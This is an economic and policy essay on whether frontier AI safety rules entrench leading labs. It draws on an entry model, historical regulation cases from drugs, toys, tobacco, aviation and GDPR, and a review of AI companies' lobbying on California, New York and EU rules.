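A standard economic model shows how large the effect of a fixed cost could be. Suppose that all firms are identical and sell the same product. The price is a − bQ, where Q is the total amount sold, and each unit costs c to supply. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given. With n firms in the market, each earns (a − c)²/[b(n + 1)²] before it pays its fixed cost, F. New firms enter until these earnings only just cover F, which gives

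n + 1 = (a − c)/√(bF).

Suppose (a − c)²/b is 100. If F is 1, n + 1 is 10, so the market has room for nine firms. If a safety rule raises F to 4, n + 1 falls to 5, and the market has room for only four. The concentration index for equal firms is 10,000/n, so it rises from about 1,111 to 2,500, passing the 1,800 mark.

| | F = 1 | F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 9 | 4 |
| Concentration index | 1,111 | 2,500 |
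| Price minus unit cost, as a share of (a − c) | 10% | 20% |
| Benefit to customers beyond what they pay | 40.5 | 32 |

The four survivors charge more but make no extra profit, because the higher price only covers their higher fixed costs. To profit from the rule, a firm needs an advantage over the others. If one lab already did all the required testing, its fixed cost would stay at 1 while its earnings before fixed costs rose to 4, so it would go from breaking even to a profit of 3.

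*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can sometimes gain even without that advantage. Suppose that F starts at 7, and that two firms can survive, each making a profit of 4.1. If a rule raises F to 11.2 for both, only one can survive, and that firm makes 13.8, although its costs rose as much as its rival's. This works if the rival is the one to leave and can avoid the cost by leaving. A developer cannot recover what it spent training its last model, but it can avoid the cost of testing its next one by not building it.

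A market with fewer firms is not always worse. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) used the same model in *Free entry and social inefficiency* to show that too many firms may enter, since each pays the full cost of setting up but gets much of its business by taking customers from the others. With F at 1, the total benefit in the example is highest with about 3.6 firms, rather than the nine that enter. If the government raised F to 4 with a license fee and returned the money to the public, the total benefit would rise from 40.5 to 44. If firms instead had to spend the extra money on compliance, it would fall to 32, and the rule would be worth having only if it added at least 8.5 units of safety benefit. Mankiw and Whinston warn that the result can reverse when firms sell different products and customers value variety. The calculation also omits the political power of large firms, which many antimonopoly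 critics care about most.

### What limits the effect

In the example, the rule quadruples fixed costs. A real frontier developer's fixed costs are already so high that a safety rule is unlikely to raise them by a similar proportion. If training a model costs $1 billion and compliance costs $10 million, F rises by 1 percent. The number of firms the market can support falls from 9 to 8.95, so only a firm already about to leave the market would exit. To cut nine firms to four, compliance would have to cost $3 billion per developer.

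The same $10 million is a much heavier burden on a company that spends $20 million to train a specialized model, because it raises the company's fixed costs by half. In a market of such companies, the number of companies falls from 9 to about 7.2. This is the best argument for a threshold that exempts small developers, which lets a start-up enter without paying for compliance.

But a threshold creates a jump in cost. A developer just below it has to pay the full $10 million if it trains a slightly larger model. If it expects the larger model to add only $6 million in profit before that cost, it will stay below the threshold, and the firms above will have one less challenger. The jump matters less when the threshold is high, because $10 million adds 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 50 percent to the cost of a $20 million one. If a law defines the threshold by computing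 power and never updates it, the jump also grows relative to the cost of training as computing gets cheaper, because a model at the threshold will cost less to train.

Growth in demand can hide these effects. If the market doubled while F stayed at 1, it would have room for 13 firms instead of nine. A safety rule could then keep out two or three developers even as the total rose, and anyone who compared only concentration before and after the law would conclude that it had done no damage.

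### When the theory predicts entrenchment

A rule is more likely to entrench the leading firms the more of these conditions it meets, and outsiders can check most of them:

- Compliance is expensive compared with what the smallest covered developers already spend on building a model.
- The leaders' costs rise by less per unit sold than their rivals' costs, either because the leaders already do what the rule requires or because they have far more sales.
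- Customers have no good alternative outside the rule. If they can switch to an exempt open-weight model, the leaders cannot raise prices much.
- The rule demands a method that only some firms can use, when it could have set a safety goal and let each firm find a way to meet it.
- New models need official approval, and officials have no deadline.
- Developers cluster just below a threshold and stay there.

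Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, argued that a firm gets better value from a rule that burdens potential entrants than from one that burdens established competitors. Established competitors will spend money fighting a rule that threatens their profits, but companies that don't exist yet can't lobby against it. A lack of opposition in the legislature is therefore weak evidence that a rule is harmless.

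Salop and colleagues suggested using conditions of this kind as a test. If a rule could not plausibly both raise rivals' costs and increase the leaders' profits, a desire to weaken competitors cannot explain it. A rule that could do both may still be good, because a rule can protect the public while enriching the firms that asked for it.

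## Have safety rules entrenched incumbents in other industries?

Governments have regulated other dangerous products long enough for economists to check who gained, and the record is mixed. The American drug law of 1962 hurt small companies far more than large ones, but federal safety rules for airlines did not stop dozens of new carriers from launching after 1978. In several famous cases, the evidence of entrenchment is weaker than the case's reputation suggests.

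### Drug approval after 1962

From 1938, an American company with a new drug had to submit evidence of its safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and could generally start selling it if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962 Congress also required companies to prove that a new drug worked. It ended automatic approval, so companies had to wait for the FDA's decision.

The industry had not asked for the law, which began as an antitrust project of Senator Estes Kefauver. He had spent years investigating drug prices and wanted to make companies license their patents to competitors. His bill was in trouble until news broke that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Congress then unanimously passed a version that kept the provisions raising the cost of entry but left out compulsory licensing, which would have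 reduced market power.

Peltzman, the economist who later softened Stigler's theory, published the best-known estimate of the effect in 1973. American companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman fitted a model to the years before the law and used it to predict how many would have been introduced without the law. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page by critics of the agency, the model predicted 41 a year, which implies that the law prevented about 25 new drugs annually.

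Peltzman's estimate probably overstates the law's effect, because his method attributes to the law everything that changed after 1962 and was not in his model. Drug research was becoming less productive in other countries too, so Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* considers international comparisons alongside Peltzman's estimate. Peltzman's count of new drugs also doesn't show whether the law favored large companies, since a fall in that number could hurt large and small companies equally.

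Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, dealt with both problems. He used productivity trends in Britain as a control, so that he would not attribute a worldwide slowdown to American regulation, and he grouped companies by research spending. Small American companies suffered what he called "devastating" losses of research productivity. The largest companies lost only a little, and the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for it. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts this outcome, which occurred here under a law that the largest companies had not sought.

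Large companies may also have benefited from the agency's caution. An honest official with two equally uncertain applications can reasonably move faster on the one from a company whose work the agency already knows. This can happen without any lobbying, though a newcomer would find it hard to tell from favoritism.

There is also some evidence that making approval easier increases competition. *Peltzman Revisited* examines generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. After Congress renewed the generic drug review program in 2017 and approval became easier, many more competitors entered and consumer prices fell.

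The safety gain is real but hard to measure. The FDA reviewed drugs already on sale and found that about a thousand lacked good evidence that they worked. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, Peltzman compared the benefit of removing such drugs with the loss of effective ones that never reached the market, and found the loss larger. Thalidomide is a poor argument for the law. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the old rules because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the application. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who think the 1962 requirements would not have stopped it.

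A licensing system for frontier models would resemble drug approval, since developers would need official permission before release, but a transparency law like California's SB 53 does not resemble it much. Drug companies can also withstand longer delays than AI developers. A good drug sells for decades, while a model is out of date within months, so a review lasting years would ruin the leading labs along with everyone else.

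### Toy testing after 2008

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toymaker, and its subsidiary Fisher-Price recalled more than two million toys because of lead. Several dozen other companies also issued recalls. Congress responded in 2008 with strict limits on lead and on phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. It also required manufacturers to have products for children aged 12 and under tested by independent laboratories.

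Mattel spent more than $1 million on lobbying that year and pushed hard for an exception, according to an Associated Press report carried by Claims Journal (2009). The exception allowed a manufacturer to use its own laboratory if it could show that a "firewall" protected the results from company pressure. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) approved seven Mattel laboratories, the first to qualify, without issuing a press release. It approved two more in April 2010, as Kerr (2010) reported in *Mattel can use own labs for safety tests*. Other manufacturers could apply for the same treatment, but only if they had their own laboratories.

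For a small maker, the cost per toy mattered more than who did the testing. An importer told the CPSC that testing a handmade German doll would cost at least $2,350, which comes to $23.50 per doll on sales of 100 and about a quarter of a cent on sales of a million. The agency's economists had predicted this problem for small makers in 2011, and CPSC's *Regulatory Flexibility Act Review of Testing and Labeling Regulations* gave examples a decade later. A maker of wooden toys with about 1,000 products had expected to pay $1 million for each round of tests. It cut this to about $50,000 by testing shared parts once instead of every finished toy, but it also dropped many unusual products that sold in small numbers. Several makers of custom cribs left the market.

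Congress softened the law in August 2011. According to CPSC's *Small Batch Manufacturer's Registry Information*, a company with revenue of $1 million or less could skip some third-party tests on any product if it made no more than 7,500 units of it a year. The revenue limit rises with inflation and had reached $1,480,296 by 2026. About 2,300 businesses registered in 2019. The exemption does not cover the tests that the agency considers most important, such as those for pacifiers and for small parts that a toddler could choke on. It also does not help mid-sized companies, which the doll importer complained were too big to qualify and too small to spread the cost of testing over many sales.

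CPSC staff found no evidence that the law made the toy industry more concentrated. Small businesses made up more than 98 percent of American toy manufacturers in both 2008 and 2017, and the number of one-person businesses grew, probably because they could now sell online. Imports of toys, dolls and games were worth about $20 billion in both 2009 and 2019.

These figures cannot settle the question, because staff counted companies but did not measure their sales. If a market had two giants and 98 small toymakers, and the small toymakers' combined share fell from half to a tenth, small businesses would still make up 98 percent of companies. The review does show that small toymakers survived as a group, which some of them had doubted.

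The law seems to have worked against lead, the hazard that prompted it. Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 31 in 2013 and 12 in 2019. Nineteen of the 2008 recalls involved lead, and none did in 2013, according to CPSC's *Global System of Toy Safety Works to Keep Kids Safe*. Recalls are an imperfect measure, since they also depend on how hard the agency looks. CPSC's *New data shows toy recalls declining toy injuries increasing* reported in 2010 that injuries had gone up, but lead testing would not prevent injuries such as falls from scooters.

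The similarity to AI is mostly in the testing. Frontier developers have their own testing teams, and if a law required independent tests but accepted a lab's own team as long as it was firewalled, the big labs would be in Mattel's position. The costs are less similar. A toymaker pays for testing again with each new design, sometimes on sales of a few thousand dollars, whereas a frontier developer has a few models, each with enormous sales.

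### Tobacco and the "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA power over cigarettes, fits the story of bootleggers and Baptists better than any other case. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, campaigned for the act alongside public health groups. The tobacco industry had long resisted FDA control and defeated it in the Supreme Court in 2000. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) dates the company's change of position to that year.

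Philip Morris's rivals opposed the bill. Oneindia (2007) reported that Reynolds American, which made Camel, feared that limits on advertising would freeze everyone's market share, and that opponents nicknamed the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act." Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, which supported regulation, accounted for $83 million of the $155 million that the tobacco industry spent on lobbying from 2003, according to the Washington Examiner column *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, though not all of that money went on this bill.

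The law gave Reynolds reason to worry. Cigarettes already on sale could generally stay there, but a company with a new product had to show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health," unless the product was similar enough to an existing one to take an easier route. According to MoneyWeek's *How Big Tobacco will benefit from US anti-smoking laws*, almost no cigarette could meet that standard. An analyst quoted in *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations* expected the law to raise profits mainly by weakening small discount manufacturers.

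Evidence that this happened is weak. Before Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015, Altria had about half of the market, Reynolds 25 percent and Lorillard 15 percent, according to PYMNTS. The Open Markets Institute's *Cigarette & Tobacco Manufacturing* gives later shares of 54 percent for Altria, 29 percent for Reynolds and 8 percent for Imperial Brands. The top three companies held about 90 percent both times. The market was highly concentrated long before 2009, mainly because of mergers and Marlboro's growth.

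Shares could have stayed stable because the law froze the market, or because smokers are loyal to their brands and few investors want to start a cigarette company. Nobody can separate these explanations without a comparable market that had no such law. E-cigarettes offer a hint, since they spread quickly before the FDA began regulating them in 2016, and the first one it authorized, in 2021, belonged to Reynolds.

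The health benefit is no easier to measure. The Federal Trade Commission (2012) reported that the major manufacturers sold 10 percent fewer cigarettes in 2009 and another 3 percent fewer in 2010. But the federal cigarette tax rose by 62 cents a pack in April 2009, two months before the law passed, and the increase probably explains most of the 2009 drop.

The politics of this case give AI critics more reason to cite it than any other, but its economics apply less well to AI. An exemption for existing products is very valuable to the owner of Marlboro because the cigarette has hardly changed in decades, while a similar exemption for an existing AI model would be nearly worthless after a year.

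### Two kinds of permission to fly

For forty years, starting in 1938, an American airline needed both safety and economic approval from the federal government. It had to show that its aircraft, crews and maintenance met federal safety standards. Separately, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between which cities and what they could charge. The airlines of the time had supported this system, and Congress gave them permanent rights to the routes they already flew. A newcomer had to prove that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could dispute this at a hearing.

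Between 1950 and 1974, the Board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and it granted none. It had no authority over flights within a single state, so Pacific Southwest Airlines in California and later Southwest in Texas could fly without its permission. They charged about half as much as airlines on interstate routes of similar length. They also had to meet the same federal safety standards, so the cost of safety had not kept new airlines out of the interstate market.

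In 1978 Congress removed the economic controls on airlines, over the objections of most large carriers, but kept the safety rules. Dozens of new carriers started within a few years, and fares fell. The rate of fatal accidents continued to decline, partly because of better aircraft and navigation. Regulators sometimes struggled to keep up with fast-growing new carriers. In 1996 a plane operated by ValuJet, a three-year-old discount airline, crashed in Florida, killing 110 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then tightened its supervision of new carriers.

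Most of the new airlines eventually failed or merged, and four companies now carry most domestic passengers. Safety certification allowed new airlines to enter the market, but keeping the industry competitive also required antitrust enforcement, access to airport gates and willing investors, none of which the FAA controlled.

### Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft

Anthropic has proposed aviation-style testing for AI models, but aviation is also the best-known example of how such a system can fail. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so the law lets it delegate work to the manufacturer's employees. Under a system the FAA adopted in 2005, Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved much of its work on the agency's behalf.

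Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software that many pilots did not know about pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Congressional investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the FAA, and that the agency's managers had at times sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In 2020 Congress strengthened the FAA's control over manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf.

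The Boeing case is good evidence that a regulator can come to depend on a company for knowledge, but poor evidence of entrenchment. Airbus certifies its aircraft in Europe under a comparable arrangement, and developing an airliner costs billions of dollars, so delegation adds little to the barriers facing anyone else. Boeing also did not gain in the end, because US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months and Airbus moved further ahead. Passengers suffered most from the weak oversight, and an AI regulator that had to rely on the labs' own staff could fail the public in the same way without shutting out any competitor.

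### Privacy law in Europe

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the large American technology companies had lobbied to weaken, took effect on May 25, 2018. Although it is a privacy law rather than a safety law, it is the most useful recent comparison because it covers software and researchers could watch thousands of firms respond almost day by day. It requires companies to limit the personal data they process and to have a legal basis, such as consent, for processing it. Violators face fines of up to 4 percent of global revenue.

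*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the outside vendors that websites use to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so the researchers could record which vendors a site used by visiting it. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from a user in France.

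| Change compared with before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | −15% | Back to earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms. Johnson and colleagues found the same increase in concentration whether or not a website asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that websites, not visitors, made the choice. A website could share responsibility for a vendor's mistakes, so a well-known vendor may have looked safer. Similarly, a hospital that fears liability for the AI model it uses may choose OpenAI over a start-up, even one that complies fully with the law.

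The recovery is harder to interpret. Use of vendors had been growing for years, so it could return to its old level and still be lower than it would have been without the law. The researchers had no clean control group to check this. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old habits when they noticed. The effect might have lasted longer if the law had been enforced as written.

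The second major study reports larger numbers but has more serious problems. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2 percent. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the missing ones would have included hits as well as failures. The researchers estimated that the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 percent in the long run.

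Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the study had no control group and overlooked Google's purge of outdated apps, which began in 2018 and was the first in the store's ten years. Almost 117,000 apps vanished on a single day more than a month before the GDPR took effect, which looks much more like a decision by Google than thousands of developers withdrawing their apps at once. The number of apps in Apple's store fell far less. Europe also generated under 18 percent of Google Play's revenue, which makes it harder to attribute the loss of a third of the world's Android apps to the GDPR.

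This criticism seriously weakens the claim about exits. The claim about new apps holds up better, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, where Google's purge could not have had an effect. Of the 650 German developers they surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. But the decline in new apps began before the law took effect on both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app boom may have been ending anyway.

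Neither study shows that the largest app companies gained. A market can lose half its new products without becoming more concentrated if those products would have taken customers from small and large companies alike. Apps intruded less on users' privacy after the law, but that trend had begun before it.

### Which features went with entrenchment?

What applicants had to prove mattered more than whether they needed permission. Airlines needed permission from both the Civil Aeronautics Board and the aviation safety regulators. The safety regulators asked whether an airline could fly safely, and they held established airlines to the same standards. The Board asked whether the public needed another airline, a test the established airlines had never had to pass, and it let them oppose the application. The tobacco law also set a test for new products but exempted old ones. A frontier AI law would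 be similar if it let existing systems stay on sale but required new developers to show that their systems' benefits justified the risk.

Fixed costs for each product mattered most in determining which firms suffered. They hurt small drug companies, makers of unusual toys and probably new app developers. They predicted market concentration less reliably. Concentration rose for a time among web vendors but did not clearly rise among toymakers. Lawmakers can reduce the damage with exemptions, as Congress did for toys, but exemptions create a new problem around the threshold. In France, where many labor rules begin once a firm has 50 employees, firms just below that size are noticeably less likely to innovate.

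Lobbying is a poor guide to who benefits from a law. The largest drug companies gained from a law their industry had resisted, and Google gained, at least briefly, from one it had tried to weaken. Philip Morris and Mattel got the provisions they wanted, but nobody has shown that either took much business from rivals as a result. A lab's support for or opposition to an AI bill is therefore weak evidence of how the bill would affect competition.

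These half dozen cases also don't show how often safety rules entrench incumbents, and famous cases like these probably exaggerate the danger. Economists tend to study a rule when someone already suspects it does harm and when it took effect suddenly enough to compare before and after. The drug law and the GDPR met both conditions. Few researchers have studied whether elevator inspections favor large elevator companies, and if a study found that they don't, critics of regulation would have little reason to cite it.

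Counting surviving toymakers can also bias an estimate the other way, because it leaves out companies that never started because of a rule, and that may be the rule's main harm. Industries also become concentrated without safety rules. Google came to handle about nine in ten web searches worldwide while facing almost no safety regulation, and if Congress had passed a search-engine safety act in 2000, many people would now blame it for Google's dominance. A fair estimate would start from every safety rule adopted in some period, including the dull ones, and compare the regulated industries with similar ones that had no new rule.

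## Have AI companies shaped safety rules to their advantage?

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Earlier in the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need licenses, and Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

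A license requirement is a direct barrier to entry, so critics have often treated this offer as an admission. Altman's threshold would have made the barrier fairly narrow. A start-up building a chatbot on someone else's model would not have needed a license, but a company training a rival to GPT-4 probably would have. The industry also disagreed about licensing. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM told senators that she did not think the country needed a new agency, and that rules should cover particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. IBM was not among the leaders in frontier models, so it had little to gain from restrictions on who could build them.

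Congress never created the agency. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. By then OpenAI was much larger and had much more to protect. His shift may reflect the change of president as much as any change in his views, but it is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to use licenses against rivals.

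### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

A month after Altman's 2023 testimony, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission about the EU's draft AI Act, which placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems. In September 2022, OpenAI had argued to officials in a seven-page paper that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had similarly lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on whoever applied a model to something risky, not on the company that built it.

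OpenAI also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its output for human work. It wanted exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave developers of foundation models a shorter list of duties. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist a human decision. An analyst at the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that this exemption was very close to what OpenAI wanted.

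The law became softer after OpenAI tried to soften it, but OpenAI may not have caused the change, since much larger companies were asking for similar things. The accusation of hypocrisy also depends partly on timing, because OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before Altman's testimony and two months before it released ChatGPT. But Altman was still complaining about the Act in May 2023, when he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon took this back. The companies avoided stricter rules only temporarily, since the final Act of 2024 put additional duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

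The changes OpenAI wanted would have helped its competitors too, because any company building a general-purpose model would have had fewer obligations. That includes European start-ups such as Mistral, which later lobbied for lighter rules itself. The obligations would have shifted to businesses that use the models, which often know much less about how they work, and the public would have suffered if those businesses handled them badly.

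### Which companies backed which rules

Later fights involved more companies. The table covers two California bills, New York's RAISE Act, the 2025 proposal for Congress to block state AI laws for ten years (federal preemption), and the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption (2025) | EU code (2025) |
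|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked to comply through federal or EU rules instead | Welcomed the final version | For | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | – | – | For | Signed |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step after the governor signed it | Opposed, through the AI Alliance | For | Refused to sign |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | For | Signed |
| Anthropic | Opposed at first, then gave hedged support | Endorsed | Welcomed the final version | Against | Signed |
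| Andreessen Horowitz (investor) | Opposed | Criticized | Opposed | For | – |

A dash means the company took no prominent public position of its own, but it may still have had one. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) report that trade associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and that large corporations may have more control over what those associations say. They also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

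If safety rules protected the leading AI companies from competitors, those companies should have wanted SB 1047. OpenAI and Google, both leading developers of closed models, opposed it. Opposition from Andreessen Horowitz and Meta is weaker evidence, because both had reason to fight the bill even if it would have protected OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it would oppose a rule that shielded OpenAI from competition. Meta published the weights of its best models at the time, which made safety duties harder for it to meet.

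Opposition weakened as the bills became milder. SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Anthropic, the only leading lab to endorse SB 53 before it passed, had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a duty to publish one required little new from it. Anthropic may have been looking for an advantage, or it may have written the policy because it thought every company should have one.

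### Who is spending money on AI politics?

AI companies and their investors entered the 2026 midterm campaign with far more money behind lighter or purely federal rules than behind state safety laws. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

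On these figures, Leading the Future and Meta had over nine times as much to spend as Anthropic had given. The comparison leaves out Public First Action's other donors, and all three sums date from early 2026, before most of the campaign. It is still evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict safety rules. Meta's and Brockman's money is stronger evidence than Andreessen Horowitz's, for the same reason as in the table.

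Lobbying is similarly tilted toward industry. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, when the total number of AI lobbyists there rose by 120 percent. In Brussels that year, 77 percent of senior Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* reports that IBM had around ten full-time lobbyists working on AI, and describes IBM and Meta as campaigning against regulation. These figures measure effort and access but don't show what the companies gained from their lobbying.

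### What researchers have found

Researchers have studied influence over AI policy by interviewing experts, classifying news stories and counting citations. None of these methods can show that a company changed a particular rule, but they give some idea of what companies ask for.

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Their definition of regulatory capture included both weak laws and barriers to entry. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influence which problems policymakers worry about and how policymakers frame those problems. Experts cited direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, in 13 interviews and influence over academics in 10.

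Most of these experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them were doubtful. One said that AI developers had yet to commercialize their products successfully, so they weren't aiming to use regulation to keep competitors out. That reason no longer holds, because the labs' revenue has grown so fast. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter compared with the cost of a billion-dollar training run, which is still a good argument for frontier developers. Most interviewees did not think American policy was already captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. The study is limited because nobody from a company that develops general-purpose models took part, and because the interviews came before the fight over SB 1047.

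Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news coverage instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping the technology, and looked for them in 100 articles. Of these, 25 came from experts' existing collection of articles about capture, and 75 were Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

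That does not mean that companies captured 249 rules. The second-largest category, after public messaging, was evading existing law in areas such as copyright, privacy and competition, which may be misconduct but is different from shaping a new rule. The coding also required a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and they initially listed exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. News coverage is also a poor guide to how often companies lobby. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters stories, a gap that probably reflects what Reuters covers more than how companies behave. Birhane and colleagues call their work descriptive and make no claim about what caused any regulatory outcome.

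The researchers' list of arguments is more useful for testing the moat theory. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that the government should hold other companies to a higher standard. But a company that wanted a barrier to competitors would presumably present it as a safety measure. The researchers used a separate label, "ethics washing," for companies that claim to protect safety but do little about it.

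Public comments to US agencies offer a more direct record because companies write them. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence than other organizations. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did in comments of the same length, so companies may leave the legal argument to the groups that represent them. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of those citations were to work that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

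The researchers did not test whether any of this changed a rule. They cite another study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Companies may be more likely to change a rule through private meetings than through public comments.

### Do companies use voluntary standards to avoid binding law?

Big companies fought SB 1047, but critics have a good answer, which is that companies like safety rules as long as they can write them and nobody can enforce them. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes this case. An analyst who read OpenAI's paper for Perrigo similarly complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

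Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, give the most developed account of how this might work. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between using technology to avoid existing law and trying to change the law, and argue that safety research can be a way to change it. Labs test their models for dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model passes some threshold. The labs present these tests as rigorous enough to support the promises, but also say that the science is too young for binding rules. More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible and legislation seem less urgent. Yew and Judge point to Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, which called the immaturity of this science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

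Yew and Judge claim only that the same safety work can protect the public and fend off regulation. They do not claim that safety techniques are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not show that any legislature delayed a law because of such work. Anthropic may also have been right about the science, since a law that required a particular test in 2024 might have locked in a bad one.

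Later events support them only in part. California's SB 53 made it a legal duty to publish a safety framework, which the labs had already been doing voluntarily. Their voluntary commitments did not prevent legislation, at least in California, but they did influence what it required. One expert in Wei and colleagues' study had suggested that large companies might want their voluntary practices made law, since their competitors would have to catch up.

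A voluntary scheme can also put pressure on rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models if they choose to be certified by a private body. If OpenAI had the certificate and a start-up could not afford it, only the start-up would have to worry about those lawsuits, and investors would notice. The framework is meant to limit this danger by letting several certifiers compete on cost and methods.

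### Weakening a rule and using it against rivals

Most of the lobbying on record has sought to weaken rules, including OpenAI's requests in Brussels, the opposition to SB 1047 and the campaign for federal preemption. Weakening a rule may leave the public less safe, but it does not make the market harder to enter, because smaller developers are spared the cost too.

The changes a company requests in a draft rule are better evidence of its aims than its public statements, because a company that wants to keep out rivals and one that wants to prevent a disaster will both say they support strong safety rules. A company that asks for a higher threshold or a longer deadline is trying to weaken the rule. If it asks lawmakers to cover smaller developers, or to require a method it already uses and others do not, it may be trying to exclude rivals. Perrigo describes several requests for lighter duties,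 but none for heavier duties on a competitor.

The best candidates for attempts to exclude competitors involve open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic want tighter scrutiny of these models, which would fall mainly on their competitors, although the safety argument for it may be correct. Companies that favor open models also lobby for their own business model. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout SB 1047. In 2021, Google asked the EU to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law does so in many cases.

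Companies can also use the accusation of capture as a lobbying tool. The essay *reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can defeat a rule by warning that big business is behind it, which works best on people who already distrust big business. Wei and colleagues similarly question accusations that seem to serve the accuser, with Andreessen Horowitz among their examples. A legislator who hears that a bill favors OpenAI should therefore check whether OpenAI supports it and who is paying for the warning.

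## Which firms do frontier safety laws burden?

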